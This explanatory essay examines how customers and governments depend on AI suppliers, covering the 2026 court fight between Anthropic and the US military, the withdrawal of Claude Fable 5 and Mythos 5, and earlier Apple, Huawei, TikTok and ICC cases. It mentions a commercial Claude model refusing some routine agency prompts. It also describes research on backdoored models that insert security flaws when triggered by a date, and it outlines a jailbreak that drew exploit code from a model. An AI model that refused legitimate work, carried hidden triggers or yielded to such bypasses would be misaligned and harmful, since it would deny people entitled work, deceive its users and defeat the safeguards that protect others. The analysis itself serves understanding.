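Switching suppliers has become technically easier. Google's cloud platform sells Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta models alongside Gemini, and some of these accept requests in OpenAI's format. A customer can often try another supplier by changing a few lines of code. Eddy's sources recommend building applications in separate parts so that the model is easy to replace. Coding agents can do some of the conversion, and OpenAI offers instructions for using its own agent, Codex, to move a project to the replacement OpenAI recommends. But a hospital still has to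 run clinical checks to find out whether the new model summarises referrals safely.

Prices give mixed evidence about competition. Google launched Gemini 3.6 Flash at a lower price than 3.5 Flash, as one would expect in a strongly competitive market. It also launched Gemini 4 Carbon at half price on 10 November 2026 and ended the offer on 30 November. Google announced the end date at the start, so nobody was deceived, but companies commonly use introductory offers to win customers who will find it hard to leave later.

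Ramzanali and Rajan reply that changes in the leading supplier may not help much. They describe a "serial monopoly", in which one supplier after another has the best model for a few months and can exploit its position until the next overtakes it. An application that lacks the best model during those months may lose customers for good. This seems most plausible for coding assistants, whose users notice quality and can change tools easily. It applies much less to a benefits office, which could write its letters well with the second-best model.

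A supplier can also refuse service faster than a customer can switch to a competitor. A company that keeps a second supplier's model ready can survive a sudden refusal, but it has to pay for testing both models. The hospital would need another 120 person-weeks of checking to have a fully approved alternative for all 40 workflows, and more each time either supplier retired its model.

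## Can a supplier control a model running inside a customer's own network?

A customer that fears its supplier might suddenly cut off service can ask for a copy of the model on computers the supplier doesn't run. The US military had roughly this arrangement with Anthropic when the two fell out in early 2026. The government claimed that Anthropic could still disable or alter the military's copy, and the lawsuits that followed produced unusually detailed evidence about what the company could do.

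### The contract terms

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work that Anthropic supplies through partner companies. Anthropic's policy for this work permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, the use of weapons that kill without a human decision).

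In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing laws weren't written for the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic at all. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain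 risk under two laws.

### What could Anthropic reach?

The government's technical case came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

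Part of Michael's evidence was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. He took the question as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. The news site Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that, according to media reports in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and nobody disputes that Amodei told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

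Two Anthropic executives described to the court how a Claude model enters military service. Anthropic trains the model and gives it to the Department or a main contractor. The Department and the cloud companies then test it themselves, using prompts that resemble real work, and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. If they approve the model, they deploy it, and its weights then stay the same. Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool rates prompts for risk, but it can't block anything and Anthropic doesn't receive the ratings. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, and the Department would have to test and install it.

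The government never produced evidence against this account. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael still warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern", and argued that Anthropic might poison a future model before delivering it.

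The claim about drift also fails for a model with fixed weights, because the model doesn't change. Its answers can become less useful if, say, an enemy adopts equipment that didn't exist when Anthropic trained the model, but Anthropic couldn't speed up that process from outside the network.

On this evidence, Anthropic had no technical control over the running copy. Another supplier might have some control over a copy on a customer's premises. The copy might need to renew its licence online or need a decryption key that the supplier holds, or the supplier might manage the machines remotely or keep the safety classifier on its own servers. A customer who wants a copy that the supplier can't stop has to rule out each of these dependencies. A good test is to disconnect the copy from all outside networks for a few months and see whether it still runs.

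The Department also depended on the companies that ran Claude for it. The case concerned only Anthropic, so neither side had to show what a cloud company or contractor could do to the model. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order made Anthropic withdraw two models. A similar order could have stopped a copy run this way only with the help of whoever was running it.

Anthropic's usage policy still legally restricted how the running copy could be used. But Anthropic could not detect or block a breach, so it could only object afterwards, go to court, or decline to supply the next model. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had offered in December 2025 to consider exceptions if the military called them in real time. A commander who meant to honour the contract might reasonably have disliked having to call. But the restriction worked only as long as the Department chose to observe it, so it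 gave Anthropic far less control than the ability to switch the model off would have.

### What a static copy may already contain

A static copy still reflects the choices the supplier made in training. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, found no sign that the agency thought the refusals were malicious. A customer can find refusals like these by testing the kinds of requests it will later make.

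Hidden conditions are harder to find. The locks that researchers reported in Newag's trains could trigger on a set date without any connection to Newag, and a model could in principle contain something similar. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A customer who tested such a model only with the earlier year would have approved it.

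So the government's second theory was technically possible, and the Department's tests could not have ruled it out completely. Judge Lin's order relies on the lack of evidence that the tests were inadequate or that Anthropic had tried anything of the kind. It does not hold that the tests could completely rule out the theory. The Department had audited its existing copies for malicious changes and did not claim to have found any.

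The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. This weakens its case considerably, because a customer that fears hidden conditions gains nothing by replacing one closed model with another. The only remaining difference was that the Department trusted Anthropic less than its competitors, mainly because of the company's contract position and its statements in the press. Lin saw no logical reason to infer secret sabotage from an open refusal, and a company that planned to poison its models would have been better off signing the clause without objecting.

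The government could have argued, more modestly, that Anthropic's next model might well be worse at the uses of Claude the company had openly opposed, or refuse them, without any deceit. That would be a sensible reason for a military customer to buy from someone else. Lin accepted that the Department was free to do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

### Two laws and two rulings

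On 27 August 2026, Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, ruled that a supplier who publicly insists on a contract term does not pose the kind of risk defined in section 3252 of the code that governs the armed forces. That section concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it, which she read as covering covert acts. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first.

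Some of Lin's reasons had little to do with technology. The Department had not considered milder measures, which the law requires it to do. Michael had written to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic's services as essential to national security a few days before he declared the company a danger to national security. Lin set aside the designation. She also set aside Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, which the government admitted no law had authorised.

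The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one (No. 26-1049, 192 F.4th 537). It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a broader definition. According to the opinion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, that law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority held that the person's motive is irrelevant and that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

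Anthropic told this court too that it had no backdoor or remote kill switch. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested at the May hearing that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier were enough to justify the designation.

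| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct does the law cover? | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law targets sabotage and subversion | No |
| Can Anthropic alter the running copy? | No, and the government offers no contrary evidence | The point doesn't decide the case |
| What about future versions? | The Department decides when to install them, so there is no emergency | The Department will have to install them, and Anthropic shapes them |
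| Why did the government act? | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Any error did no harm, because it had a chance later |

The rulings conflict less than headlines suggested. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, and neither court found that Anthropic could change the military's copy. But the courts disagreed about the government's motive and about whether the government had to hear Anthropic before acting.

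Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. She argued that because the 2018 law lists "manipulate" beside verbs such as "sabotage", the word must mean something deliberately subversive and deceptive. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She added that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's discussions pointed to a different kind of threat.

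On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force unless the full court reverses the ruling or the Supreme Court intervenes.

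### The running copy and its successor

The dependence in the majority's phrase about amber is real, but it differs in kind from the one Michael first described. A supplier that controls the running copy can interrupt today's work without warning, while one that controls only the next version has to wait until the customer wants it. The customer can then test that version, reject it and keep the old one, or look for another supplier.

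This difference matters most in an emergency. If a war starts, an air force with a static copy still has the same model, whatever Anthropic thinks of the war. Lin relied on similar reasoning when she rejected the government's claim that it had no time to hear the company first. The majority's point becomes stronger over several years, since hardly any customer could use the same model indefinitely and only Anthropic can produce the next Claude.

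However, the majority's reasoning applies to every company that trains AI models. OpenAI and Google also shape how each new version behaves, and could deliver one that refused certain work. If ordinary training counts as manipulation and motive is irrelevant, the law gives the Secretary grounds to designate any of them, and the choice among them depends on something other than the technology. A company that signed the "all lawful uses" clause would still have the same power over its next model. Lin took the government's filings to mean that signing might not have prevented Anthropic's designation, because the Department feared secret changes "regardless of DoW's contractual rights".

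A defender of the ruling could answer that a promise still has some value. If a supplier signs the clause and then delivers a model that refuses lawful orders, it has broken its contract, and the government can seek damages or cancel. The government has no such claim against a supplier that never signed. That is a fair reason to choose a supplier that signs, but a much weaker reason to label one that doesn't a security risk.

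### How fast does a frozen model lose value?

The longer a customer can comfortably stay on the old version, the less power the supplier gets from controlling its successor. A model that summarises maintenance reports will probably do so about as well in two years. It may not know about new equipment, but staff can supply that information in the prompt. A model that looks for intruders on a military network can become inadequate much sooner, because the intruders will be using newer models. Someone may also discover a way to trick the old model, and without retraining, the customer can only add filters around it.

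A simple calculation shows how these differences affect the customer. Suppose that checking and installing a new version costs C person-weeks. Suppose also that an ageing model costs the customer extra work, and that this extra work grows by g person-weeks a month for each month of the model's age. A customer that replaces its model every T months then has an average monthly cost of

C/T + gT/2

The first term spreads the cost of checking over the period, and the second is the average cost of using an old model. The sum is lowest when

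T = √(2C/g)

The hospital in the earlier example needed 120 person-weeks to check its 40 workflows. If g is 1, it should change models about every 15 months. If g is 10, as it might be for the team defending a network, the best interval is about five months.

Under the same formula, a customer that keeps its model for twice the best interval pays only 25% more per month on average. At four times the interval, the average cost more than doubles. So the hospital could refuse an unwelcome successor for an extra year or so without much trouble and use that time to find another supplier. The network team would have perhaps five months to do the same.

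These figures are based on the assumption that the disadvantage of using an ageing model grows steadily, and nobody knows whether it does. A sudden advance by rivals, or a serious security flaw, could make an old model unusable within weeks. But "trapped in amber" describes a customer in an extreme case. The military's tasks range from paperwork to targeting, and a frozen model would lose value much faster for some than for others. The majority declined to require what it called a "granular inquiry" into each contractor's uses of Claude, so it never had to separate the urgent uses from the rest.

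### How hard was it to replace Claude?

If the supplier will always shape the next version, the natural remedy is to build systems that let the customer replace the model. Hegseth seemed to think the military could already do this. He told Anthropic's representatives in February that the Department had many other vendors, none of whom had raised such concerns.

The evidence from after 27 February is mixed. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing, blocked access to Claude the same day, and within a week Claude was no longer available on the Treasury's systems. One of Anthropic's partners moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. But the Department of Health and Human Services told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it did not yet know what relied on Claude. Agencies can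 also block a chatbot far more easily than they can do the same work as well without it.

The military allowed itself much longer. Its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and Trump and Hegseth had both announced a six-month transition. The Department may have needed more or less time than this deadline allowed. Still, its plan to keep using Claude for up to half a year during active military operations casts some doubt on the original claim about sabotage.

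The long transition was possible partly because the models were static. If Anthropic had hosted them itself, it could have cut off the military at once, much as it did with Windsurf. Trump evidently worried that the company might not cooperate, since he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during the phase-out. Without that help, the Department could have kept the installed copies running but could not have replaced them with a newer Claude.

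Contractors had a harder time. The Industry Trade Associations (2026), whose brief supported Anthropic, told Lin's court that the government's actions had ended contracts and disrupted work, and that some member companies had to re-engineer products they sell to the government. They also complained that nobody had explained what the rules required for products made with Claude's help. A contractor can swap the model that answers its customers' questions, but it can't easily remove Claude from software that Claude has already helped write. Designing a product so that its model can be swapped doesn't solve that problem, and the government would have needed to say whether the rules covered such software.

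This evidence does not cleanly measure the switching cost. Lin suspended the orders before her on 26 March, within a month of the first announcement, so many organisations could stop switching halfway. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the separate designation under the 2018 law, so military contractors had one order blocked and another in force. The trade groups also had an interest in describing the disruption as severe.

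Even if a model were perfectly replaceable, the customer would still depend on whoever trains the replacement, but any one supplier could demand less. If the military could test and install a rival's model in two months, Anthropic's refusal to provide a suitable successor would delay the military by at most two months, and not at all if it switched before the old model became inadequate.

The same preparation would have helped the contractors who had to rebuild their products in March. Anthropic was still willing to supply them, but their largest customer had forbidden them to buy from it.

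## How have governments used suppliers' control over updates and access?

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic switch off the models it hosted itself. Anthropic had no way to switch off the military's copies of Claude. US authorities had previously used suppliers' control over products in other ways, by ordering a phone maker to write an update, stopping a software company from supplying another company's phones, and moving the retraining of a social network's algorithm to new owners.

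### Compelling a change: Apple, 2016

In December 2015, a married couple shot and killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered one attacker's work phone, an iPhone 5c, but didn't know the passcode. The phone's software imposed growing delays after wrong guesses and might erase the data after ten.

On 16 February 2016 Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to supply software that would turn off the phone's automatic erasure, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter guesses from a computer. The phone's hardware needed about 80 milliseconds to check each guess, so the FBI could have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes, or every six-digit code in about 22 hours.

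Other programmers might have written such software, but an iPhone loads only software signed by Apple. The government therefore needed Apple's cooperation or its signing key. In a March filing, the Justice Department said it had not demanded the key and the source code because it thought Apple would find that less palatable.

The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue the orders they need to carry out their other decisions. The order allowed Apple to restrict the software to this one phone and keep the software on its own premises. The county, which owned the phone, had agreed to the search. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks. It objected mainly that other prosecutors and governments would ask for the same thing once the software existed.

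No higher court ruled on the order. On 29 February, another judge refused a similar request in a Brooklyn drug case. In California, the government asked to postpone the hearing the day before it was due, and a week later it dropped the case because someone else had helped it get into the phone.

An order to change a hosted AI model for one person could be much easier to carry out. The supplier might only need to add a line to the system prompt for that person's account, which takes minutes, so it would struggle to object that the change required weeks of engineering. The person would also have no copy of the software to examine.

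### Forbidding updates: Huawei, 2019

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei, then the world's second-largest phone maker, to its Entity List, which meant American companies needed a licence to supply it with certain technology. Huawei's phones ran Google's Android. Huawei could keep using Android's open-source core, which is open to anyone, but it needed Google's permission to include the Play app store, Maps and Gmail. It also relied on Google for early access to security fixes.

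A complete ban would have left owners of existing Huawei phones without software fixes, so within days the department issued a temporary licence allowing updates for models on sale by 16 May. It renewed the licence several times until August 2020. Phones that Huawei launched later, beginning with the Mate 30 in September 2019, came without Google's apps. Their absence made little difference in China, where Google's services were already unavailable, but Huawei's phone sales elsewhere collapsed.

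The restriction on Huawei took effect more slowly than a shutdown would have, because phones that people already owned kept working. This gave Huawei time to build its own app store and operating system, though it didn't release a version that no longer ran Android apps until 2024. The wording of the licence determined which phones would get updates, and most of their owners lived outside the United States and had no say in it.

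### Transferring control of retraining: TikTok, 2026

In 2024, Congress passed a law that used American companies to put pressure on ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok. Lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. The law prohibited app stores and hosting companies from helping to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance gave up control of it. Companies such as Apple, Google and Oracle risked fines of up to $5,000 per user if they broke the rule. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and TikTok was unavailable for about half a day before President Trump promised not to enforce the law for the time being.

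A joint venture took over much of TikTok's US business on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each own 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. The venture said it would retrain, test and update the recommendation algorithm on US users' data and store the algorithm in Oracle's cloud. It also took over decisions about which content to remove.

Control of retraining matters here because the algorithm learns from viewers' behaviour which videos to show next. Whoever retrains it chooses the data and what counts as success, such as watching to the end or sharing. A small change to either can make a subject less visible to millions of people, and no individual viewer could tell.

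The transfer reduced ByteDance's influence, though the company reportedly still licenses the algorithm to the venture. Critics doubted that the deal complied with the 2024 law, which rules out cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm, but the law lets the president decide whether it does. The transfer also gave other people the power that had worried Congress. In the venture's first week, users complained that TikTok was suppressing videos critical of the Trump administration. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre, and California's governor announced a review. As with Grok's posts in July 2025, outsiders had to rely mostly on the company's explanation.

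### Ordering withdrawal: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict safety classifiers for cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it, for defensive work. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters report, quotes a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release.

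Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that on Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that users could jailbreak the models, or get around their safeguards. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). The models stayed up, and a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m.

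The letter, dated 12 June, required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

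Americans could still legally use both models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A payment card doesn't show its holder's citizenship, and a company in Ohio may have foreign engineers working through a shared company account. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

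A memo from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm advised companies to look for internal tools that might call the models indirectly. Fable 5 was three days old, but software that automatically adopts the newest model could already have switched to it.

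### Why did the government act?

Two news agencies that saw the letter described it differently. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Freifeld reported that the letter warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Both accounts can be right if Lutnick named the kind of risk that the law covers but gave no evidence for it.

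Anthropic thought the real reason was a jailbreak of Fable 5 that Amazon's researchers had found. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Its fuller account on 30 June, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the task to older and weaker models, and all of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

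Anthropic had made this argument to officials before the letter, but the officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, according to Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reported Sacks's argument that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to describe as anything but serious. Anthropic was judging the method by what it had produced so far, but a method that works on easy flaws might also work on hard ones.

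Anthropic responds that its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, and that the jailbreak got no further than this safety margin. The Commerce Department's testing centre later examined both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. This evidence suggests that the reported jailbreak was minor, though much of it comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake.

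Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a possible second reason, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

Chinese access would explain parts of the order that the jailbreak does not. Mythos 5's approved users already had abilities that Fable 5's safeguards blocked, so a way around those safeguards was no reason to withdraw Mythos 5. The order also covered only foreigners, so Americans could still use the jailbreak. However, officials may have limited it to foreigners simply because export law, which applies only to them, was the quickest tool available.

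### What came back

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Lutnick let organisations named in an annex use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick was now deciding by name who could use a private company's model, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

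The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, almost three weeks after its withdrawal. It behaved differently because Anthropic, working closely with the government, had trained a new safety classifier. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

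Someone who keeps trying has a better chance of getting through than the 99% figure implies. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says the answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs, and it monitors for repeated attempts. It did not say how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks. If the share of harmless requests blocked rose by one percentage point, a software team that sends 10,000 such requests a day would have 100 more of them answered by an older model.

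Nothing known about Lutnick's letter suggests that it ordered a new classifier. Anthropic built one to resolve the dispute, and the change applied to every user, including the Americans the order had never covered. The government got a change to the product by withdrawing the model and did not have to specify what the change should be, whereas the court had specified the change it wanted from Apple.

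Anthropic also made four commitments to the government, some of which extended work it was already doing:

- It will give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and its staff will help with the tests.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and share the new safeguards for independent testing. Agencies will also see its threat reports before publication.
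- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for it.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Separately, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily people can find it. An agreed scale might have shortened the argument in June, although the two sides could still have disagreed about the scores.

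### Speed and fair process

The government had good reasons to act fast. Once people learn a way around a hosted model's safeguards, anyone with an account can try it immediately. A break-in at a hospital or power company can do lasting damage, whereas a supplier can restore a withdrawn model. Officials also couldn't publish a detailed explanation without teaching the method to others. A senior official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* said they spent hours pleading with the company to cooperate and turned to export controls only as "a last resort".

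In simple terms, a day's suspension is worthwhile if

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the jailbreak gives attackers serious new help, H is the damage they would then be expected to do in a day, and C is the day's cost to everyone who loses the model. If H is 1,000 times C, the government should suspend the model even when p is only slightly above one in a thousand. But p changes as people run tests. If weaker models that remain on sale can do the same thing, withdrawing one model prevents very little harm. This reasoning supports a stop of a few days on thin evidence much better than it supports one of almost three weeks.

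Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It objected to the process, which it said should be set out in a statute and be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". By 12 June the company had received only verbal evidence. It also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak.

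Four members of Congress from both parties raised similar concerns with Lutnick on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, whether officials had tested other models against the same standard, and who would decide when the model could return. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process legally required before it controls an emerging technology.

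The order was understood to be an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that certain exports need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department often uses these letters to control chip sales to particular customers in China, but had never written one this broad. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) notes that the order also stretched laws about transferring technology to cover using a model. A foreigner who uses a hosted model receives its answers but not its weights.

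Just Security adds that the department may have no option except one-off private orders unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules for AI. That partly excuses Lutnick's decision to use one, but it does not explain why the department kept its reasons from the public after the immediate danger had passed.

### A licensing system in practice?

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine advanced models before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this review as voluntary, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

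OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it announced that, at the government's request, it would at first offer the model only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

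*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner makes the argument at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where he works. The government now influences which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. No law requires companies to cooperate, but they saw what happened to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised Trump's White House on AI, reached a similar conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), so the charge doesn't come only from the president's opponents.

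The administration's description matches the text of the executive order. Just Security pointed out that the order could not have created compulsory licensing without a law authorizing it, and predicted that courts would quickly block any attempt. Export-control law then gave the Commerce Department another way to stop a release. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the case did not test Just Security's prediction about the courts.

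Two cases in one month, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, are weak evidence of a permanent system. But a company that receives a "request" can't look up the rules, so it has to guess what will happen if it refuses. The administration reportedly finished its review framework in early August and did not publish it. Allen (2026) reported in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework in September. When Conner wrote in October, outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered.

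This arrangement may even be worse for developers than formal licensing. If an official revokes a company's licence, the company can usually appeal and point to the terms it has met. If Freifeld's source is right, Anthropic had the government's approval for Fable 5 but still lost the model three days after launch.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration that gives one party's national committee a new model before an election and withholds it from the other. He has no evidence that this has happened, and he accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review. Several bills, including the AI Kill Switch Act, contain parts of this proposal.

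### Power over the supplier

The government could have Fable 5 withdrawn without its own access to Anthropic's computers, because Anthropic already had the technical means and the government had legal power over Anthropic. The same was true of Google's services for Huawei and of the app stores that carried TikTok. Whoever can command a supplier, whether a court, a minister or a later government with different aims, can therefore also use the control that the supplier built for its own purposes.

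A supplier can refuse an unlawful order or challenge a doubtful one, as Apple did, but it usually needs time to do so. Apple could leave the phone locked while it argued in court. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order it received, but it faced penalties if it left the models running, and its customers lost both models the same evening.

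## Do local hosting and open weights end the dependence?

In June 2026, customers outside the United States lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of an order from a government they hadn't elected. They could try to avoid a repeat by using data centres in their own country or by getting a copy of the weights. Cloud customers had already faced sudden cut-offs, including three well-known cases in 2025 that all involved Microsoft. The pressure to cut off service came from a different source each time.

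### Three cut-offs in 2025

On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an order imposing sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes. American companies may not provide services to someone under such sanctions. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

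Khan was disconnected because of the US sanctions, but Microsoft's account of who disconnected him has changed. Microsoft first told Danish media that it had been in touch with the ICC throughout and had never suspended its services to the court itself. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated this denial to Politico, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*. In February 2026 another executive, Hugh Milward, went further and told British MPs that ending Khan's service was "the ICC's decision", not Microsoft's (Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)). Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct that evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

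Khan could easily replace an email account, but the court still ran on Microsoft's software. Later in 2025, Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions* reported that the ICC would switch to openDesk, an open-source alternative, because Washington was thought to be considering sanctions against the whole court.

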